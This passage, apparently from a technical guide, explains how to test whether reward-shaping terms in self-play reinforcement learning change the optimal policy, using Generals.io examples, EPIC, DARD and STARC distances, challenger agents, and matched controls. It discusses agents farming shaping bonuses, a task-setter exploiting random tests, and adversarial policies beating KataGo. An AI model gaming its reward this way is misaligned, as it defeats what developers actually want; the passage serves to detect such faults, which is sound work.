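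Unlike Dota 2 or Stratego, the task-setting game gives the setter no terminal reward for winning. In a game with a winner, a designer can remove the shaping term, or make it telescope, and the agent is left with a reward for winning. The setter's objective is the solve rate itself, so potential-based shaping would only preserve a best policy that is already bad. The developers want a solver that becomes good at real software work, which neither role's reward measures.

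Wei and colleagues expect extensive self-play in a two-player zero-sum game to lead to very strong play, because a player can profit from an opponent's mistakes only by winning. With more training, a setter that improves at its own game may instead find the random test. They therefore recommend stopping well short of the setter's best strategy, keeping the setter close to its original instructions, and basing its tasks on a large and varied collection of real code.

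## Tests of the reward function

A designer can check for many of the faults described so far before starting a long training run, using only the code that computes the shaping term F and some recorded or simulated games. Most of the tests in this section show whether F telescopes, but not whether it changes the best policy. A term that doesn't telescope may be too small, or too closely tied to winning, to change it.

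### Equal totals

If F comes from a potential that is zero at the end of every game, all complete games from the same starting position have the same discounted total of F. The designer can test this by adding up the shaping rewards in each recorded game, discounted at the learner's rate, and comparing the totals.

The table shows three Generals.io games, with rewards of 0.01 per cell of land lead and no discounting.

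| Land lead during the game | Gains only | Every change, lead kept at the end | Every change, reset to zero at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 40 → 100, win | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0 → 60 → 20 → 80, loss | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 → −30 → −50, loss | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Only the last column passes. The test finds both the bonus for gains and the forgotten reset.

The test also detects a missing discount in the shaping term, provided the designer discounts the sum with the learner's γ. Suppose the shaping reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the learner uses γ = 0.99, and a game lasts 100 moves. If the potential rises from 0 to 1 on the first move and stays there until it resets to 0 on the last, the discounted total is 0.63. If it rises on the 99th move instead, the total is 0.004. Without discounting, both totals would be zero and the test would not reveal the fault.

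Even when F telescopes, its total can differ between games with different starting positions, because the total is −Φ(s₀). *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) compared rewards by the correlation between their episode totals, on a task in which a point moves along a line from a random start. The measured distance between two rewards that differed only by a potential was 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it should have been 0. The designer can avoid this error by comparing games with the same start or by adding Φ(s₀) back first. The land lead avoids this problem because it is 0 at the start of every map.

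Equal totals in the recorded games are weaker evidence than unequal ones. For example, a bonus for capturing castles adds nothing to any total if nobody in the sample captured a castle. Unequal totals prove that F doesn't telescope, but F may still leave the optimal policy unchanged. If a random event adds or subtracts 0.5 with equal probability whatever the agent does, totals vary from game to game, but the average is the same for every policy.

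Listing the bonus totals separately for wins and losses helps, because a bonus is more worrying if it is larger in losses than if it is larger in wins. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) includes this breakdown in a navigation experiment that supplies the same distance signal once as a potential and once as a bonus that doesn't telescope.

### Loop sums

Suppose approaching the enemy general earns a reward of 0.1 and retreating carries no penalty. An agent that repeatedly steps forward and back earns 0.1 per two-turn cycle. Over a game of 2,048 turns, it can complete 1,024 cycles and earn 102.4 in total, while the rewards for a win and a loss differ by 2. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return from cycling forever is 0.1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 5.

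The designer can find such loops by searching the recorded games for repeated positions and adding up F between the two visits. Exact repeats are rare in Generals.io because armies keep growing, so searching for moments when the quantities in the bonus, such as the distance to the general, return to earlier values is more practical. A short script that makes an agent step back and forth, or trade one cell with a partner, can test loops that no recorded player tried.

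With discounting, the shaping rewards from a proper potential Φ sum to (γᵐ − 1)Φ(s) over a loop of m moves from state s. Dividing a loop's discounted sum by γᵐ − 1 therefore gives the potential that s would need. The two-move lap above requires a potential of about −5, but standing still for one turn earns nothing, which requires a potential of 0. No potential produces this bonus, because the same state would need both values.

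Loop sums are good at finding rewards that an agent can farm, and they show how much each lap earns. They don't find bonuses that an agent can collect only once, such as one for the first capture of each castle, although these can also favour a worse policy. A loop with a positive sum may still be harmless if an opponent wins while the agent repeats it, or if delaying a win loses the agent more reward than each lap earns.

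### Fitting a potential

The designer can search for the potential Φ that best reproduces F, instead of checking particular loops. The program chooses the values of Φ that minimize the sum of squared differences between F and γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) over all recorded moves from s to s′. Φ is fixed at zero for finished games. The part of F that the fitted potential does not reproduce on each move is the *residual*.

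In an example with two positions, Far and Near, an agent receives a shaping reward of 0.1 for moving from Far to Near and nothing for moving back. Without discounting, the best-fitting potential is 0.05 higher at Near than at Far. This potential accounts for +0.05 on the way in and −0.05 on the way out, leaving a residual reward of 0.05 for each move, which the agent can collect repeatedly by moving back and forth.

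The sample must include moves that end games. With γ = 0.99 and only these two moves, a potential of −5.03 for Far and −4.97 for Near fits with zero residual. That potential would be correct only if the agent received about 5 for ending the game, as it would under proper shaping. Adding one recorded move that ends the game from Near with no shaping reward brings the residual on the first two moves back to about 0.05.

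If no position recurs, the program can fit almost any bonus by giving each position its own potential. The only remaining constraints are that all games share a starting position and that the potential is zero at the end, so the fit reveals no more than the equal-totals test. Building the potential from a few quantities, such as land and armies, and checking it on games left out of the fit is more informative. However, a residual may then mean only that the potential needs another quantity.

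A neural network can represent more complicated potentials, but a large residual may then come from poor fitting. Gleave and colleagues tested such a method, which also adjusts the scale of one reward. On the point-on-a-line task, it measured a distance of 0.58 between two equivalent rewards. A set of 25 comparisons took over eight hours.

### Training on the shaping term alone

A short training run with the terminal reward removed shows what F encourages. If F telescopes and the potential is zero at the end of the game, the discounted total of F per game should stay flat. If the total rises, F favors some ways of playing over others, and watching a few games shows which ones.

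Suppose random play collects 0.3 per game from a bonus of 0.01 per captured cell, and an agent trained on the bonus for an hour collects 8. The range of shaping totals is then at least 7.7, nearly four times the difference between a win and a loss. The earlier calculation from the rules gave an upper limit of about 20 for the same bonus, so the true range is between 7.7 and about 20.

The designer should also record how often the agent wins. An agent that captures land to reach the enemy general, and wins more as a result, is less worrying than one that trades the same cells back and forth. The designer should test against both an active and a passive opponent, because two copies trained on F alone may cooperate in ways that a real opponent would punish.

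Gleave and colleagues warn that judging a reward by the agent it produces confuses faults in the reward with failures of training. The same problem affects a short training run, which finds only behavior that is easy to learn. The total shaping reward may stay flat because the agent missed a loop that would increase it. Even if the total rises, winning may still be the best policy under the full reward.

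### Solving a smaller game

The direct test of whether shaping changes the optimal policy is to shrink the game until a program can solve it exactly, then solve it with and without the shaping reward. Lu and colleagues describe the standard approach for a stochastic game. The program fills in the payoff table for each state, assuming equilibrium play afterwards, and finds that table's equilibrium. For a two-player zero-sum game, it can start with rough state values and repeat these steps until the values converge.

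Suppose the last move of a small Generals.io game is an attack on a general from the north or the south, and the defender can guard only one side. The attacker wins if it picks the unguarded side and loses otherwise. The designer adds 0.2 to the attacker's reward for attacking from the north, where there is a castle. The table gives the attacker's reward, and the defender's reward is its negative.

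| Attack, guard | Terminal reward | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| North, north | −1 | −0.8 |
| North, south | 1 | 1.2 |
| South, north | 1 | 1 |
| South, south | −1 | −1 |

Under the terminal reward, both players choose each side half the time. Under the shaped reward, let q be the probability that the defender guards the north. Attacking from the north is worth 1.2 − 2q, and attacking from the south is worth 2q − 1. These are equal in equilibrium, so q = 0.55. The attacker still mixes evenly, because it gets the bonus for going north whichever side the defender guards.

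The attacker's bonus has therefore changed the *defender's* strategy. An opponent who always attacks from the south wins 55% of games, so the defender's exploitability in terminal reward is 0.1. A test of only the attacker, whose reward the designer meant to shape, would have missed this.

Comparing the policies from the shaped and unshaped games directly can mislead when a game has several equilibria, because a solver may return a different one each time. In a zero-sum game, a safer test is to calculate the exploitability of the shaped game's equilibrium policies under the terminal reward. If it is zero, those policies are still optimal. This test can miss a problem when both players can collect a bonus at once, because the solver may return the ordinary equilibrium and overlook one in which both players repeatedly collect the bonus.

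The answer applies only to the small game. Games on a small map are short, which can hide the harm that a bonus does far from a win. Solving the game on maps of several sizes shows whether the effect grows with map size.

### EPIC

The five tests examine F by itself. Several published methods instead compute a single distance between two complete rewards, which for shaping would be the terminal reward and the shaped reward. These methods first convert each reward to a standard form that is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping.

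Gleave and colleagues introduced the *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison*, or EPIC. Its standard form replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) with

The canonicalized reward for taking action a in state s and reaching state s′ is R(s, a, s′) + γ × (average reward for moves out of s′) − (average reward for moves out of s) − γ × (average reward over all moves).

The averages are over actions and next states drawn from chosen distributions. Raising the potential of s lowers the reward for every move out of s equally, so subtracting the average cancels the change. The second term cancels the effect of changing the potential of s′, and the last removes any constant.

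For example, let the land lead be either low or high, with all four moves equally likely and no discounting.

| Move | Every change | Standard form | Gains only | Standard form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low → high | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| High → low | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Low → low | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| High → high | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

The potential disappears completely, and the bonus for gains reduces to a reward for changing the lead in either direction, the same incentive as in the least-squares fit.

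EPIC then measures the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of moves and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by a potential and a positive scale factor, and 1 for opposite rewards. If what remains of F is uncorrelated with the terminal reward's standard form, the distance is 0.05 when F's remainder has a tenth of the standard deviation and 0.38 when the standard deviations are equal.

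Gleave and colleagues prove a limit on how much true return an agent loses by following the best policy for the other reward. The loss is at most

16K‖R‖ × distance/(1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward. K is large enough that neither reward's best policy ever makes a move more than K times as often as it occurs in the sample. The limit is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and both K and ‖R‖ equal to 1, a distance of 0.01 allows a loss of 16, eight times the difference between a win and a loss. The result is useful mainly because it shows that the loss vanishes as the distance goes to zero, if the sample covers the right moves.

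To test that condition, Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze. It matches the true reward except near one remote spot, where it gives more than the real goal does. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on moves by a random player and 0.00005 on moves by an expert, because neither went near the spot often. On a mixture of both, it was 0.397. Agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4 under the true reward, while agents trained on the true reward scored −5.2. A bonus that no player has yet learned to exploit could go unnoticed in the same way, so the sample of moves should include random, expert and mixed play.

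EPIC is fast enough to use while designing a reward. A quick version made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training agents for the same task took about four hours.

### DARD and STARC

EPIC's averages include moves that the rules don't allow, such as a jump in the land lead from 0 to 300 in one turn. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) built a reward that was correct for every possible move and random for impossible ones. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.64, although agents trained on it did just as well as agents trained on a correctly shaped reward.

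Their *Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance* (DARD) averages over next states that a model of the environment predicts. It still cancels any potential, and it put the same reward at a distance of 0. On a simulated robot arm, EPIC placed one learned reward at 0.165 from the true reward and a second at 0.182, but agents trained on the first scored 33 and agents trained on the second scored 82. DARD correctly placed the second reward closer to the true one.

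Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD is sensitive to noise when all nearby moves have almost the same reward. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) write that nobody has proved a limit on lost return for DARD and that some impossible moves still affect its result.

STARC, short for *Standardised Reward Comparison*, is a family of distances. One version picks any fixed policy, such as random play, and estimates its value V(s) in each state under the reward in question. The standard form is the average over next states of

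R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′).

Shaping with a potential Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s), which cancels the change to the reward. Averaging over next states also removes differences that depend only on chance, such as the difference between a 50% chance of a reward of 1 and a certain reward of 0.5. The method then scales the results for both reward functions to the same size and measures the distance between them.

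The guarantee is stronger than EPIC's. If the second reward rates policy B at least as highly as policy A, switching from A to B loses at most U × distance × (best return − worst return) under the first reward, where U is a constant. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, so if the distance is large, following the second reward loses a correspondingly large share of the first reward's range of returns for some pair of policies.

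But that pair need not include the best policy. The distance is zero only when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. If two policies win equally often but one captures more cells, a bonus of 0.0001 per capture breaks the tie and makes the distance positive, even if the same policy remains optimal. Like unequal totals, a positive STARC distance therefore doesn't prove that the optimum has moved.

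Skalse and colleagues compared the methods on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and the return actually lost was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for this version of STARC. In a larger environment they had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimate was 0.90 instead of 0 for two rewards that differed only by a potential, and 1.71 for exact opposites. The estimates still ranked the rewards sensibly, but a single estimate means little on its own. A designer can calibrate them by adding a random potential to the terminal reward and treating the estimated distance between the original and the modified reward as the zero point.

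### Newer distances

In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) address samples that contain few of the possible moves. A 10-by-10 grid has 10,000 pairs of states, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. EPIC's averages cancel a potential only if they run over matching sets of states, so gaps in the data can leave part of the potential uncancelled. Their *Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance* adds averages to reduce this error. They also object that STARC's value estimates can take about as much computation as learning a policy.

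In tests that included StarCraft II, the new distance grouped rewards from the same agent better than EPIC and DARD did. This helps with recognising agents, but it is less direct evidence about lost wins than the comparisons by Skalse and colleagues. Sparse data are also less of a problem for a hand-written F, because the designer can compute it for any move the rules allow.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) tests a reward by checking whether it puts outcomes in the preferred order. It proves that, when episodes never end, potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve this order only among outcomes with the same distribution of starting states. A designer who ranks recorded games by their shaped totals should likewise compare only games that start alike.

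### Holding the opponent fixed

The first three tests apply unchanged to games between learners. A telescoping term cancels in every game, whatever either player does, so the tests can use records of games against any opponents, and they find more faults when the opponents are more varied.

The published distances assume a single learner in a fixed environment. Skalse and colleagues leave games with several learners to future work. To apply DARD or STARC to Generals.io, the designer has to freeze an opponent, whose replies then become part of the transition probabilities. EPIC's formula doesn't use those probabilities, but the opponent still determines which moves appear in the sample.

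The result can depend on the opponent. In the Finish/Farm game, an agent never receives the bonus against an opponent who always finishes, so the shaped and terminal rewards are identical in practice and the STARC distance between them is zero. Against an opponent who always farms, the same bonus makes farming better than winning.

Repeating the comparison with passive, aggressive and earlier versions of the agent as the frozen opponent is more informative, and the largest distance matters most. If the STARC distance were zero for both players against every possible opponent, both rewards would give the same best responses and therefore the same equilibria. Testing a few frozen opponents can't establish this, and self-play will produce opponents that the designer didn't include.

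## Tests of the trained agents

Tests of the reward function can show that a shaping term rewards the wrong behaviour, but the designer has to test a particular agent to find out whether it has learned that behaviour. The average reward and the win rate, the two numbers that developers usually watch during self-play, are very weak evidence of this.

### Why self-play curves stay flat

In a symmetric zero-sum game, an agent playing a copy of itself wins half the time and has an average return of zero, however well it plays. In the earlier Build/Harass game, building beats harassing 60% of the time, but harassing earns a bonus of 0.3, which is also subtracted from the opponent's reward. Suppose training gradually raises the agent's probability of harassing from 50% to 100%.

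| Probability of harassing | Shaped return, self-play | Win rate, self-play | Shaped return against a builder | Win rate against a builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 0.05 | 45% |
| 75% | 0 | 50% | 0.075 | 42.5% |
| 100% | 0 | 50% | 0.10 | 40% |

The self-play columns would be the same if training had produced a perfect builder instead. Against a fixed builder, the shaped return doubles while the win rate falls, which is over-optimisation. If the designer doesn't subtract the opponent's bonus, the self-play return does change, but it rises from 0.15 to 0.30 as the agent gets worse.

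Many games favour the player who moves first. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first player in phantom tic-tac-toe, where neither side sees the other's marks, averages 0.67 at equilibrium. The average over both seats is still zero in self-play, so it can't show whether the agents are near equilibrium. Comparing the first player's average with its equilibrium value is not a reliable test either. In a variant of the game, one approximate solver produced a pair of policies whose matches averaged 0.543, close to the equilibrium value of 0.550, but their exploitability was 0.287, compared with 0.0004 for a better solver's policies.

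### What to log

The designer should log the terminal result and each shaping term separately, and record the bonuses before subtracting the opponent's. In Build/Harass, the raw bonus climbs from 0.15 to 0.30 per game because the agent is harassing more. The self-play win rate stays at 50%, so the designer can't tell from this log that harassing reduces the agent's chance of winning. Keeping the same log for test games against a fixed opponent reveals both the increase in harassing and its effect on wins.

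When both players farm a bonus together, their shaped returns rise together, episodes get longer, and more games end in draws or time-outs. All of this happens in the Finish/Farm game, where each player earns 0.02 per step while both farm, and a player who finishes first wins. The table assumes that both players farm with the same probability at each step, that γ is 0.99, and that nobody subtracts the opponent's bonus.

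| Probability of farming | Shaped return, each player | Average length | Games unfinished after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01 | 1.3 steps | 0% |
| 90% | 0.08 | 5 steps | 0% |
| 99% | 0.66 | 50 steps | 2% |
| 99.9% | 1.67 | 500 steps | 67% |

The average terminal return is zero in every row. If the designer subtracts the opponent's bonus, the two players' shaped returns can't rise together, so the only remaining signs that shaping has changed the agents' play are the raw bonuses, the length of the games and the time-outs.

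Players who defend better take longer to beat, so long games do not prove that agents are farming the bonus. The Generals.io agent that Straka and colleagues trained only on wins and losses averaged about 730 turns per game in self-play. A designer who sees games of that length under a shaped reward should compare them with games between unshaped agents before suspecting the bonus.

### Matches against other agents

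Frozen earlier copies of the agent are the easiest opponents to obtain. In Build/Harass, the finished agent scores 45% against the version it started from, which chose at random, so training has made it worse. Against a pool of only recent copies, all of which harass, it would score 50%, and the test would not show the decline. The pool should therefore include copies from before the shaped return began to rise.

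An outside opponent, such as a rule-based program or a human, doesn't share the agent's training history. It must also be strong enough to distinguish good agents from mediocre ones. The Generals.io agent won 88% of its games against humans rated below 80 on the public ladder, but 70% against those rated 100 or more. Straka and colleagues kept the frozen agent available for more than five months and published its games, which gave people time to look for weaknesses. It still won 12 of its last 15 games against the two strongest humans. However, 15 games is a small sample, and people test only the strategies they think of.

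Another useful opponent is an agent trained on the terminal reward alone. In Build/Harass, that agent learns to build, and the shaped agent wins only 40% of games against it. This match shows whether the designer would have done better without shaping. It doesn't show why the shaped agent loses, because stopping training too early could have the same effect.

Rudolph and colleagues criticise the field's reliance on direct matches, which can mislead in non-transitive games such as rock-paper-scissors. In their experiments, however, direct matches ranked seven learning algorithms in much the same order as exact exploitability did. Matches therefore seem good enough to identify clearly weak agents, at least in the five games tested, but a win over one rival doesn't rule out a serious weakness against another.

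### Training a challenger

The designer can search for such a weakness by freezing the agent and training a challenger to beat it, as Littman did in his football game. A challenger trained against an agent that always harasses learns to build and earns +0.2 per game, which is the agent's exploitability.

The challenger has to train on the terminal reward. If it trains on the shaped reward, building against a harasser earns −0.1 and harassing earns 0, so it learns to harass too. It then wins 50% of its games, and the test does not reveal the weakness.

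The challenger should also see only what a normal player can see. A search program that had to guess the hidden cards never won more than 26% of its games against the rule-based Gin Rummy expert of Kelidari and colleagues. The same kind of program won 85% when it could see those cards. A challenger in Generals.io that sees through the fog would find weaknesses that no real opponent could exploit.

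The frozen agent must choose its moves in tests as it will in actual use. Kelidari and colleagues always played the agent's most probable legal move. This is reasonable against a fixed expert, but it can make an agent that needs to be unpredictable easy to exploit. For example, an agent that plays rock 34% of the time and paper and scissors 33% each is almost impossible to exploit. If it always plays its most probable move, it plays only rock and loses every round to a challenger that plays paper.

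Where the game favours one seat, the challenger has to play both equally often. Rudolph and colleagues define the exploitability of a pair of policies, one for each seat, as

[best return against the second player's policy − worst return of the first player's policy]/2,

with both returns measured for the first player. A challenger who always moved first in phantom tic-tac-toe would average 0.67 even against a perfect opponent. Averaged over both seats, its result would be zero.

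A trained challenger gives only a lower limit on exploitability, because a better challenger might win more. Rudolph and colleagues calculated the best response exactly for five games. In each game, the players can face between 6 and 27 million distinct situations, counting everything they have seen and done. Their program stores the game in a form about 1,000 times more compact than the full tree of possible moves, and takes less than two minutes per agent. Generals.io is far too large for this method, but a designer could train agents with and without a similar type of bonus in one of the five games and compare their exact exploitability under the terminal reward.

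### What challengers have found

Challengers have beaten agents that looked strong by every other measure. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) trained challengers to beat the simulated sumo wrestlers, penalty takers and runners of Bansal and colleagues. The challengers needed less than 3% as many training steps as the agents they faced. In a game where one humanoid tries to run past another, the challenger learned to collapse on the ground in strange positions, and the runner often fell over without being tackled. When the researchers hid the challenger's position from the runner, the runner almost always won, so it had evidently been losing because of how it reacted to an unfamiliar sight.

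In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) likewise trained a challenger to beat KataGo, a leading Go program. The challenger won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat the challenger. Strong players had used KataGo for years without publicising such a weakness, but once the attack was known, people could carry it out too. Researchers later trained versions of KataGo to resist these attacks, and new challengers still beat them.

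These experiments are good evidence that training a challenger finds weaknesses that ordinary matches miss, but much weaker evidence about shaping. KataGo learns from finished games, including the final score, and gets no bonuses during play. Bansal and colleagues phased out their dense reward early in training. A successful challenger therefore shows that an agent has a weakness, but not that a shaping term caused it.

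### Switching the shaping off

The designer can test the cause more directly by continuing to train the finished agent on the terminal reward alone. In Build/Harass, the agent should then switch to building, and the new version wins 60% of games against a copy frozen before the switch.

This test needs a control, as does the earlier reverse test, which adds a bonus to an agent that already wins. The control is a second copy of the agent that continues training with the shaping on for the same number of steps. If only the copy without shaping changes its behaviour and starts winning more, the shaping term was probably maintaining the old behaviour.

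If nothing changes, the shaping may have been harmless, or the agent may have stopped trying other actions. With the simplest policy-gradient learning, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, the speed of the change in Build/Harass is proportional to h(1 − h), where h is the probability of harassing. An agent that harasses 99% of the time starts to change about 25 times more slowly than one that harasses half the time, and an agent that harasses 99.9% of the time starts about 250 times more slowly. The designer can make the test more sensitive by temporarily forcing the agent to explore, provided both copies explore.

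The agent may also get worse immediately after the switch. Many agents include a network that predicts future reward, and its predictions still include the bonuses that have been removed. Even with potential-based shaping, these predictions are wrong by Φ(s) in every state. The designer can avoid this by retraining the network before the policy starts to change.

Bansal and colleagues phased out their bonus early in training. Removing a bonus from a finished agent is harder because the agent's behavior has had much longer to settle.

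### How many games

All these tests compare win rates, which vary by chance. If an agent wins half its games on average, its win rate over n games falls within about 0.98/√n of 50% in 95% of tests. Setting this margin equal to the difference of interest gives the number of games needed. An observed win rate of 40% differs significantly from 50% at the 95% level with about 100 games, while 52% requires about 2,400.

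Those numbers are a minimum. If the true win rate is 40%, about half of 100-game tests will by chance give a result closer to 50% and miss the difference. The last column shows how many games are needed to detect the difference in 80% of tests.

| True win rate | Games for the margin to equal the difference | Games to detect it 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% or 60% | 96 | 194 |
| 45% or 55% | 384 | 783 |
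| 48% or 52% | 2,401 | 4,903 |

Comparing two agents by their results against a common opponent takes about twice as many games per agent, because both results are uncertain. Kelidari and colleagues played 400 to 600 games for each setting in their broad comparisons. They note that this was enough to separate good settings from bad ones, but not to separate close neighbours.

The Generals.io agent won all of its rated games against Human.exe, the strongest earlier bot that doesn't learn. With only 13 games, however, Straka and colleagues can conclude only that its true win rate is at least 79%, with 95% confidence.

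The formula assumes that games are independent, but games against the same few people on the same evening are not, since a player may be tired or trying out one idea. Straka and colleagues therefore resampled whole days of games instead of single games when they estimated how certain their agent's first place in the Elo ratings was. In simulated matches, a designer can reduce the problem by drawing new maps for each pair of games and letting the agents swap seats on each map.

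### Agents without shaping have weaknesses too

If a challenger beats a shaped agent by an average of 0.2 per game in Build/Harass, the shaping is responsible for the entire 0.2, because an agent trained on the terminal reward would always build and have an exploitability of zero. In most games, though, the unshaped agent would also be exploitable.

Rudolph and colleagues trained agents using only the games' own rewards and the usual bonus for randomness. After 10 million steps, agents trained with one of the better algorithms had an approximate exploitability of 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in a version of the board game Hex with hidden moves. The Hex figure is the same as the harassing agent's, although these agents were trained without a shaping term.

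The designer needs a *matched control*, an agent trained in the same way but without the shaping term, and has to train equally strong challengers against both agents. If the shaped agent has an exploitability of 0.25 and the control 0.20, the shaping accounts for perhaps 0.05 of the shaped agent's exploitability. This estimate is uncertain because each challenger gives only a lower limit on exploitability, and one agent's weakness may be easier to find than the other's.

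Matching the two agents takes some care:

- *Budget.* Rudolph and colleagues suspect from early experiments that exploitability keeps falling after 10 million steps, so the agent with more training has an advantage. The designer also has to decide whether to match hours or games. In Generals.io, training on only the most informative quarter of each batch gave better agents after 24 hours, but about the same agents after equal numbers of games, because each training step took less time.
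- *Version.* Straka and colleagues found that averaging a network's parameters over roughly the last thousand training iterations made it stronger than the latest version by 65 Elo points on average, once training was well under way. This predicts a score of 59%. Testing an averaged shaped agent against the latest version of an unshaped one would wrongly credit those points to the shaping.
- *Tuning.* A control that inherits settings chosen for the shaped agent starts at a disadvantage. Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for every algorithm in every game, then trained the best five again with ten new random seeds, so that lucky runs in the first round could not distort the final results.

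In those experiments, changing only the weight of the randomness bonus drastically changed exploitability. The best average results came from weights between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in popular software range from 0 to 0.01. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving this weight, so a shaping term that makes rewards larger can inadvertently make the agent less random and easier to exploit. Tuning the weight separately for each reward function avoids attributing this effect to the shaping term.

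The control also needs several training runs, because random seeds alone can produce very different agents. Straka and colleagues trained five Generals.io agents for 24 hours with the same reward and settings. The agents' final Elo ratings ranged from 1,669 to 2,133, so the best would be expected to score 94% against the worst. In the most consistent group of five, ratings ranged from 1,721 to 1,796. Even there, the best agent's expected score against the worst is 61%, slightly more than the 60% that building scores against harassing.

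Playing more games between two agents does not help with this problem. Ten thousand games can show precisely that one agent beats another, but they still compare only one run with another. If shaping had no effect and each pair of runs were equally likely to go either way, the shaped agent would lose every one of four pairs one time in 16. With six pairs, all six would have to favour the same side to meet the usual 5% standard in a two-sided test. Kelidari and colleagues instead average the middle half of their runs and calculate a margin of error by resampling them. This method also accounts for the size of the differences.

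### Tracing a behaviour to a reward term

Anomaly detectors look for reward hacking without training a challenger. Pan and colleagues proposed a test for such detectors alongside their experiments on flawed rewards. The detector gets a trusted policy and an unknown one, compares how often they choose each action in the same situations, and flags the unknown policy if the difference is large. Their simple detectors worked for some tasks, but none was the best for all of them.

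In Build/Harass, a detector that compares agents with a trusted builder would flag the harassing agent at once. In a larger game, the designer may not have a policy to trust, and an unusual policy can be a better one. A detector would probably have flagged some of the potential-shaped Generals.io agents for their unusual styles, although their rewards were sound. A detector is therefore most useful for deciding which games to watch and which agents to test with a challenger.

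A more ambitious approach is to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces a formal framework for this called *Trait Selection Decomposition*. Its developers, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, report verifying it on several models and training methods. It is still unclear whether the framework can attribute a behaviour to one term of a shaped reward, or whether it works when the opponent is also learning.

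In a game as small as Build/Harass, the designer can work out by hand which reward makes the agent harass. If the agent switches from always building to always harassing, its expected terminal reward falls by 0.2 and its expected bonus rises by 0.3, so the bonus is what makes it harass. Plain policy-gradient learning allows the same separation in larger games, because the average update for a sum of rewards is the sum of the average updates for each reward. Many practical algorithms limit or rescale their updates, so the separate updates no longer add up exactly to the total.

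Such a calculation can also miss how shaping affects learning. If the program credits each action with the complete discounted return, a potential-based term has an average push of exactly zero, because its total doesn't depend on the agent's actions. Yet agents trained with such terms in Generals.io learned at different speeds and played in different styles from unshaped agents. The term can still affect individual updates and the network that predicts future rewards, and small early differences change which opponents the agent meets later. These effects would show up in a comparison with a matched control but not in the average push.
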